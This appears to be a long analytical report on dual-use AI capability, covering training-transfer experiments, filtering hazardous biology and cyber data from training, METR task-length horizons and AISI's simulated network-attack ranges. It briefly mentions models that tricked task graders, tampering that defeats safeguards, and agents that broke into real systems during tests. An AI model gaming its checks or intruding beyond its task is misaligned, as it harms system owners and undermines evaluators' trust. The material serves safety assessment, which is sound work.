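The ARC results suggest that success on one unfamiliar test may not carry over to another. In ARC Prize's table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. The squared scoring and the harness exaggerate the gap, and the high scores on the static puzzles in the first two tests may partly reflect practice. Even so, these models infer rules from grids very well when given examples, and apparently do badly when they have to find the examples themselves. The same designers built both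 kinds of test from the same basic notions, so the two are more like each other than either is like a laboratory project.

The March paper suggests why transfer might be limited. The foundation argued that reasoning models do well only in fields that their training data covers and where a program can check answers, since developers need such a program to train the models' reasoning. Astra's results are hard to square with a strict version of this view, unless its training included many similar games. But ARC-AGI-3 meets the second condition, because a game shows at once whether a level is complete. PDDL meets it too, because it has a checking program. By contrast, many tasks that could lead to harm give feedback late or in a form that is hard to interpret, as when an experiment fails and nobody knows which of several things went wrong. ARC Prize similarly notes that its games have fixed rules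 and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

These tests bear on the second link in the chain of claims behind "this general skill is dual-use", which is transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Current models can work out the rules of new games and solve planning problems that use meaningless names. This shows transfer to those tasks, but not yet to harmful ones. Earlier failures have lost most of their value as evidence that models can't transfer their skills. A safety argument that relied on PlanBench in 2023 or ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 would have been reasonable at the time, but wrong about the leading models within a few years and six months, respectively. A failure on an unfamiliar task is reassuring only if the model is current and the harness lets it remember what it has learned.

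## Training experiments on what transfers and what can be removed

The puzzle and planning results do not show where a finished model's skill came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 differ in age, training data and much else, and any of these differences might explain why only one can plan with meaningless words. A training experiment rules out most other explanations because it changes only one thing. If a model's coding improves after extra training in mathematics alone, that training probably caused the improvement, though two training runs can also differ by chance.

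Some of these experiments train a model further in one subject and measure whether it improves in others, which tests whether reasoning is general. Others leave hazardous text out of the training data and measure which abilities the model loses.

### Practice in mathematics, tests in other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model without chat training, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own attempts and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. The other two learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, one from long chains of reasoning and the other from brief solutions.

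| Test (scores in %) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, brief solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
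| Tasks that need little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table, including coding by 11 points. Training the model to imitate long reasoning improved its mathematics nearly as much but made it worse at coding, medicine and simple language tasks. So the training method matters as well as the subject, and a developer who trains a model only on mathematics can't assume its other skills will stay the same.

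The large gains in planning are the least convincing result. The copy trained to imitate brief solutions improved by almost 59 points in planning but by less than five in mathematics, so better mathematical reasoning can hardly be the main cause. The untrained model may have scored poorly in planning because it didn't put its answers in the format the marking program expected. Reinforcement learning raised the other three reasoning scores by an average of 9.5 points, compared with 0.9 for imitating long reasoning.

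The planning test also distorts the paper's summary measure, the transferability index, so the raw scores are a better guide. The index divides the average relative gain in other subjects by the average relative gain in mathematics. The copy that learned the least mathematics gets an index of 741.5% for other reasoning tasks, against 79.6% for reinforcement learning, because its average gain on those tasks includes an enormous planning gain and is divided by a tiny gain in mathematics.

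Reinforcement learning may transfer better because it changes the model much less than imitation does, as Huan and colleagues found. On a word problem about imaginary objects, the reinforcement-learning copy ranked its chosen words differently from the original model at 15 points, compared with 390 for an imitation copy. When asked for a resignation email, the imitation copy was prone to words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which belong in an attempt at a mathematical proof. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, suggests that reinforcement learning in domains such as mathematics mainly draws out knowledge the model already has. That would fit the small gain in medicine, since practice at algebra doesn't supply missing medical facts.

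If so, training on harmless problems can be a form of elicitation. A developer who tested a model for hazardous skills before this training would need to test it again afterwards. However, Huan and colleagues did not test for hazardous skills, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

Later experiments found that transfer varied more between domains. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training in another domain was more likely to interfere with performance in mathematics and science, while logic and puzzles were comparatively unaffected. The survey likewise found little cross-domain benefit for abstract logic, and linked this to how rarely logic appears in the pretraining text.

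In *Gym-V* (2026), models practised one of six categories of visual problem and then took tests in all six. Training on broad categories transferred to the others, while training on narrow ones such as geometry transferred poorly and could lower scores elsewhere. The paper's measure of breadth adds up a category's gains and ignores its losses, so training that helps one skill at the expense of another gets too high a score. Transfer was weaker among games with several turns, which are closer to planning. Practice on a game helped mostly with that game, and practice on FrozenLake lowered the score on 2048 by 2.7 points.

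*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in simulated household tasks, online shopping, science experiments and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training on Sokoban raised success at Sokoban by about 36 points for each of two starting versions of the model. But after that training, one version succeeded at 15% of the shopping tasks and the other at 34%. Part of that difference must come from what each version could already do, so a transfer result from one starting model may not hold for another.

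The experiments found different amounts of transfer from reasoning practice to other tasks, and they differ in too many ways to show why. Huan and colleagues used a larger model and more problems, and the later studies used other subjects, images or games. The evidence supports the view that some reasoning skill is shared, at least between mathematics, science and coding, but not that practice at any reasoning task improves all the others.

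### Leaving out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged any document containing at least two specialist terms related to biological threats. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A weaker filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restore those it judged harmless. Either filter added less than 1% to the computing required.

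The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but always picking the longest answer would score 46% on them, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that three other models had guessed correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they didn't present the options together, and instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer.

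| | No filter | Strong filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The strong filter reduced the model to guessing when the answer options were hidden, but removed only about 42% of its advantage over guessing on multiple choice. Some of the remaining advantage may be skill at multiple choice rather than biology, but reporting only one of these tests would misrepresent the filter's effect.

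General scores hardly changed. The gentler filter's two-point gain came mostly from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. With only one model per setting, both that gain and the strong filter's half-point loss could be chance. The general tests cover school and university subjects, everyday physics and finishing short passages. They don't require long plans or explanations, and the models weren't trained as chatbots or agents. Filtering left the models' general skill intact, but they had little of the skill in planning and explanation that worries assessors.

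*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares pairs of models trained with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing this text lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, which is correct only as a share of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. That margin was 8.7 points, so the model had little of this knowledge to begin with. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, code or prose, though the mathematics results were noisy. The code test measured how well the model predicted existing code, not whether it could write a working program.

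In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject because they lacked the resources for models large enough to show real hazardous skills. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in the humanities or in sciences far from medicine. When asked a health question, one filtered model said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

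The unintended losses from filtering are greatest in neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford saw a slight loss in biology, and Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. This matters a good deal for subjects whose harmful and harmless parts are harder to tell apart.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts are easier to remove than some behaviours because they come from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can find most of those documents. Filtering works poorly against rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which can develop without any particular set of documents. A review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), reaches a similar view but adds that filtering narrow scientific topics is less durable than filtering whole fields. General reasoning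 is probably even harder to filter than rudeness, because a model can learn it from mathematics, law, fiction and everyday arguments, and removing all of these would leave little training data.

### When someone else supplies the facts

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained without hazardous knowledge remains harmless when a user supplies that knowledge. They used 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial for one with it. Models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the summary, so filtering out the facts had not removed the ability to use them.

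This experiment is the best direct evidence that knowledge can be separated from skill, but the model only had to read an answer that was in the passage. It does not show that a filtered model could combine several documents, notice that one doesn't apply, or work out why a procedure had failed.

Stronger models probably could do some of this, since current ones can work out the rules of games they have never seen. Researchers could test this directly with harmless material. They could filter medicine out of one model's training data and leave it in another's, then give half the copies of each model reinforcement learning on mathematics. All four versions would answer questions about patients whose cases are not in any textbook, with and without a relevant chapter in the prompt. If the filtered model with reasoning practice nearly caught up once it had the chapter, general skill could largely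 make up for the missing training. If it stayed far behind, extensive training on a subject would provide something that a chapter in the prompt can't.

O'Brien and colleagues question whether supplied facts are a concern at all. If a search tool can find the information, the user could have found it too, so the model may offer little uplift. That seems right for a user who can make sense of the search results. The objection is weaker for the attacker described at the start, who can look up the facts but cannot organise them.

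In *Deep Ignorance*, one safeguard added after training made the models worse at using hazardous information in the prompt, which filtering did not do. But no combination that the researchers tested withstood every kind of tampering. Rathi and Radford expect that a model that must work from supplied facts will have to reason about them at length, which gives a monitoring system more to inspect. This helps only if the developer, or someone else who cares about preventing misuse, is running the monitor.

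Findings also differ on how durable filtering is. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models scored well below the unfiltered one on questions about the missing subject throughout a long course of further training on it. *DETER* (2026), which used medicine as a stand-in and models of up to about a billion parameters, found that a filtered model could match an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after very little such training. The two studies measured different things, and a model might learn to imitate the style of medical articles long before it recovers the facts. An assessor should not treat filtered knowledge as permanently gone from a model that anyone can download and modify.

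### Hacking and ordinary programming

Biology is a favourable test case for filtering, because a model can be good at most things without knowing much virology. Filtering is harder in cybersecurity, because repairing software and breaking into it both start with finding a flaw.

Experiments in this area have mostly removed either programming ability as a whole or particular pieces of memorised code. *Reveal and Release* (2025) cut a model's score on a strict programming test to zero while preserving its ability to solve school mathematics problems. Such a model would be bad at hacking, but also useless for ordinary programming. *UNBIND* (2026) suppressed 97.3% to 99.1% of a model's reproduction of particular pieces of memorised code. On ordinary programming tests, the model solved at most two fewer problems in one set and six fewer in another. Memorised programs can therefore be separated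 from programming skill, but an attacker who needs new code doesn't depend on memorised programs.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the difficult case of separating harmful knowledge from related general knowledge. It greatly reduced a model's accuracy on questions about offensive cybersecurity with minimal effect on questions about general computing. But the test does not show whether the model could carry out an attack, or whether a model that can still read and debug code could work out the missing answers.

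Hacking may require more than ordinary programming skill. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that good records of complex attacks are scarce and that security work needs specialised tools which most agents have not learned to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes AI's strength at finding flaws in public code to plentiful training data, and warns that results on tasks with visible source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code is hidden. Leaving specialised material out of training might therefore hold a model back at some stages of an attack and make almost no difference at others.

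Results from a recent large model are consistent with this picture but do not confirm it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model built for coding and reasoning. Reflection AI excluded operational material on cyberattacks from the model's training and still rated it competent, within clear limits, at autonomous cyber tasks. General programming skill may explain this competence. The limits could come from the filter or from the model's overall ability, and only a comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model could distinguish these explanations.

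Other research tries to collect hazardous knowledge in one part of a model so that the developer can delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this for biology by directing what the model learns from biology articles into a reserved set of parameters. What the model learned from unlabelled biology text tended to end up there too, so labelling errors weaken this method less than they weaken a filter. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each word. These methods would give assessors two versions of a model to compare, one with the hazardous part and one without. They are likely to work less well for removing the ability to find software flaws if the model uses the same parts to repair software and to attack it.

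### Small models and frontier models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, and those of Rathi and Radford had at most 1.8 billion. Training computation rises roughly with the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens. By this estimate, Beam's initial training took about 150 times as much computation as training a *Deep Ignorance* model. Beam then went through extensive reinforcement learning, which the smaller models did not have.

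Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtering words and phrases made the model predict medical text about as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

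But that trend may reverse. Every filter misses something, and a larger model may need fewer examples to learn from what gets through. Even GPT-2 learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English documents. A model that reasons well might also reconstruct a missing fact from harmless ones, though *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists whether this happens in practical settings as an open question. Both possibilities involve the general skill that filtering leaves in place, so results from small models, which have little of that skill, are a poor guide to whether the trend will continue.

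Few outsiders can afford these training experiments. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, says that the companies with enough money for them disclose little about their training data. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model, but that statement does not show how much knowledge the filter removed. Training a matched pair of models, one with the hazardous material and one without, need not cost twice as much as training one. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could train a filtered model first and then teach a copy the missing material. The copy would differ from a model trained on unfiltered data from the start, because it would see that material late, but comparing it with the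 filtered model would be far more informative than testing the filtered model alone.

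## Long autonomous tasks and simulated cyberattacks

Most of the models in the training experiments were too small to complete a long project on their own, so evidence about sustained work comes from the finished models of large developers. A tester gives the model a goal, a computer and some tools, then leaves it to work through dozens or hundreds of steps. Commands fail and early guesses turn out wrong, so the task tests whether the model can revise its plan. But a long task requires reasoning, planning and specialist knowledge, and the final score doesn't measure them separately.

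### How METR measures task length

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, by this measure, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can mark the result.

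METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead. The model then attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs that tricked the marking program, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. One way to write it is

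chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(t / H)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and H is the 50% horizon, since the chance of success is one half when t equals H. The slope b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

A model's time horizon can be much shorter at a higher success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a slope of about 0.41 and determine the rest of the curve.

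| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about 7 seconds (extrapolated) |

METR does not report 99% horizons, so the last row should not be read as a measurement. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the table does show that the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The model sometimes finishes work that takes a person most of a day but also sometimes fails at work that takes a person ten minutes.

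The success rate that matters to an assessor depends on the consequences of failure. A 50% chance of success is plenty for an attacker who can check the result and retry cheaply, but even 80% may be too low if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

Retries also help less than a 50% success rate suggests. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each mixed task has an even chance of success, one attempt succeeds 50% of the time overall and two independent attempts succeed at least once 58% of the time. That second figure would be 75% if every task had an even chance. Further attempts can't raise the success rate above 67%. An attacker whose task is among those the model always fails needs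 a better model or a person who can get past the obstacle.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also warns that its human times are for newcomers to a project, such as freelance contractors, and that someone who already knows the project would often be quicker.

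### Longer horizons, and the limit at 16 hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 50% horizons as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little more than threefold a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, which would be about sevenfold growth a year.

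According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the growth seems to come mainly from models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. Adapting to mistakes is the part of planning that the agents in SafeWork-F1 lacked. None of these abilities is specific to software, but nearly all the tasks are software tasks, so the finding does not show that the same models could keep a laboratory project going.

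METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed greatly between domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An AI system with a twelve-hour horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of minutes in some other part of a threat model.

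Successive doublings of a model's time horizon may not be equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the apparent speed of progress may come from the years when the leading models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes.

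By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model solves 70% of the tasks that take people 8 to 16 hours, and there are no longer tasks. Its 50% horizon must lie beyond the longest tasks, but how far beyond depends on the slope of the curve relating success to task length. With a slope of 0.8 the horizon is about 24 hours, and with a slope of 0.4 it is about 49 hours. The model's successes on short tasks give some information about the slope, but only if the curve keeps its shape at untested lengths.

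The real estimates were about as imprecise. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Small analytical choices also began to matter. METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. Changing the tasks had made less difference. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite in January, the new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above that.

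The full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such judgement may also matter in a harmful project, for instance in deciding which of several unpromising routes to pursue.

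### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR acknowledges in its paper that its tasks are tidier than most work. A program scores them, no other agents take part, few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and few punish mistakes. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes from these and other weaknesses that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. That goes too far if it means ignoring the trend, since recent models complete tasks that earlier ones could not. But the omissions make the results harder to apply to crime, because a real intruder has opponents and a mistake can end the attempt.

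Developers have begun to publish their agents' success rates on their own staff's work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's coding agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the 46% and 35% figures would cross 50% at a little over two hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview.

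The agents' success also varied widely by type of work. They succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring model training, 29% at building environments for training and evaluation, and 25% at writing code for running models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so the trend does not reflect ability alone.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The corresponding benchmark horizons, estimated from general capability scores, are 33 and 41 times as long.

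Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, while Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field may do a task up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would leave gaps of about three and four times, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. For a threat model, METR's programmers, who are new to the task, may be the better comparison in one respect, because an intruder usually has little prior knowledge of the network. In every other respect, an intrusion is probably closer to the messy work inside a company than to a tidy task scored by a program.

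Naam also reports that, among the models METR measured, a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. At Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months, which almost exactly matches the observed rate. Models with higher general test scores therefore tend to manage longer tasks. As with hazardous knowledge, though, the models' size and age could explain this correlation.

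### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) applies the same idea to hacking. Its narrow cyber suite has self-contained exercises where a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It mainly reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

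In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, which implies growth of 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which implies growth of almost six times a year. Leaving out any one model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February estimate did not depend on a single result. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

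The cyber suite's longest tasks pose the same problem as METR's. The longest takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, few of which have human timings. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted its limit on output. Because there are hardly any failures to fit a curve to, the upper bounds of both models' horizons are very uncertain.

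AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in these tests, which it calls a relatively low budget. Without this limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A fixed budget also makes models from different years comparable. But the resulting horizon is for a model with a small budget and a simple harness, and AISI says it understates what the model can do. Recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so a low limit also understates the difference between new models and old ones.

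The cyber horizon is therefore a reasonable way to track change but a poor way to decide whether a particular model is safe to release. For that decision, an assessor would set the budget at what the actor in the threat model could afford, and would want to see the success rate level off before concluding that more spending would not help.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Even the hardest exercises in the narrow suite test one skill at a time. A cyber range is closer to a whole operation because the model has to link many steps across several machines. AISI built two ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that ends in full control of the network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

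AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the first complete success on "The Last Ones".

| Model | Whole attack completed, "The Last Ones" | Average steps completed (of 32) | Whole attack completed, "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | 0 of 10 |
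| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version in May | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

The April and May versions of Mythos Preview each had only ten attempts at "The Last Ones". If the two versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, a gap of at least three successes would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The results on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, strengthen the case for a real improvement. AISI concludes that a developer can noticeably change a model's hacking ability without releasing a model under a new name. An assessor who tests one version and approves another has to allow for such changes.

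The averages also suggest that the model got through the early steps fairly reliably and then got stuck at a few hard places. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make about 220 steps in total. The three successes account for 96 of them, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps each. If every step had carried the same independent risk of failure, set so that 30% of attempts reached the end, the failures would have averaged only about 12. A small improvement at the hard places could raise the completion rate a good deal.

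In the April failure on "Cooling Tower", Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the result was little evidence either way about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A reader who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was bad at this, which is why it helps to know where a model stopped.

Models on the ranges could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for the narrow suite. In April, Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more tokens. A range result is therefore a lower bound on ability under range conditions. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A model that completes a range 30% of the time has a 66% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts.

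### Did general skill make Mythos Preview better at hacking?

Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview's cyber skills followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, the model is the clearest case yet of general capabilities having a dual use, and any developer who makes similar progress for harmless reasons will also produce a model with similar hacking skills.

The claim assumes that the jump in cyber skill was real. Some sceptics doubted this, pointing out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found that some of the confusion came from the tests. Some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5, and others were too easy to show a difference between the two models. On Epoch's combined cyber index, the April version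 of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

That index mostly measures exploit development, and Epoch found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262% more, after some companies had begun using the model to check their own software. But Anthropic had supported that work with up to $100 million in credits, so the increase could reflect spending rather than the model's skill. The security start-up AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

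Evidence from curl, a heavily audited free software program, supports the same conclusion. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. But curl is a hard test, because earlier tools may have left little to find. Epoch thinks previous models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage at this probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which saves human effort.

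The jump was real in one skill and uncertain in another, but this doesn't establish what caused it. Two facts fit Anthropic's explanation that general progress was responsible. GPT-5.5, from a different company, also rose above AISI's trend at about the same time, and METR's software horizon and AISI's cyber horizon have doubled at similar rates. But the same pattern would appear if both companies had trained their models on security exercises. The two horizons also aren't independent measures of general and harmful skill, because some of METR's tasks are cybersecurity tasks.

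General gains could also explain why Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill, unless it was less far ahead in other subjects. They would be enough to account for its hacking if it was equally far ahead in mathematics and ordinary engineering, but a lead only in cyber tasks would require a more specific explanation.

The more serious objection is that "code" is one of the three general gains on Anthropic's list. Developers train their models extensively to find and repair faults in programs, and attackers look for faults too. If most of the improvement came from that training, Mythos Preview shows that skill at repairing software carries over to breaking it. That skill is still dual-use, but the two tasks are closely related. The result would not be evidence that better reasoning makes a model more dangerous in chemistry, where there may be no comparable training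 on harmless problems.

Reflection AI's Beam had some autonomous cyber skill even though its training excluded operational attack material. This result is compatible with both readings. To distinguish between them, a developer could give copies of one capable model equal amounts of different training.

| Extra training | Result that would support it as the cause |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and science, with no programming | Cyber skill rises nearly as much as after programming practice |
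| Writing and repairing ordinary software in short tasks | Cyber skill rises here and hardly at all after the other harmless training |
| Long tasks with no programming, such as organising a large archive | Range results improve, but short cyber exercises do not |
| Security exercises | Cyber skill rises much more than after any harmless training |

One more copy should get all three kinds of harmless training, since a long attack may need code, reasoning and persistence together. Every copy would then attempt the same unpublished exercises and ranges with the same token budget. The starting model would have to be strong enough to get partway through a range, though not as strong as Mythos Preview. This requirement puts the experiment beyond most academic groups.

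Some of the targets should hide their source code, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results on targets with visible code may not carry over to targets without it. Training on code would probably help most where the model can read the target's code. If the copy trained on mathematics did relatively better when the code was hidden, its advantage would more likely come from reasoning about how a system behaves.

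Developers could also learn from the intermediate versions they keep of models they have already trained. AISI's results show that Mythos Preview's scores on the ranges rose between one version and the next, and Anthropic presumably knows what training took place in between. If that training included no security material, the gain would support Anthropic's explanation, though less firmly than a planned comparison would, because several things may have changed at once.

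### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges resemble small company networks, but they have no defenders watching for intruders and lack security tools that many companies use. AISI gives the model access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain, and tells it to attack. The designers have also placed a complete route to the goal. The model has no penalty for setting off alerts, so it can keep trying things until something works. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that these tests don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

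The missing defenders matter particularly for the question about general skill, because a model that succeeds by persistence may do well on an undefended range and badly where every failed attempt raises the chance of discovery. Avoiding detection would require different planning, with fewer attempts and more thought about how defenders will respond. But many real organisations defend themselves poorly, and an attacker who can choose among them doesn't need to get past the strongest defences. Agents have even broken into real systems during tests that went wrong.

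AISI is building ranges that are actively monitored and respond to intrusions. Models will presumably fail more often on them, which will make differences between models visible again but also give assessors more low scores to interpret.

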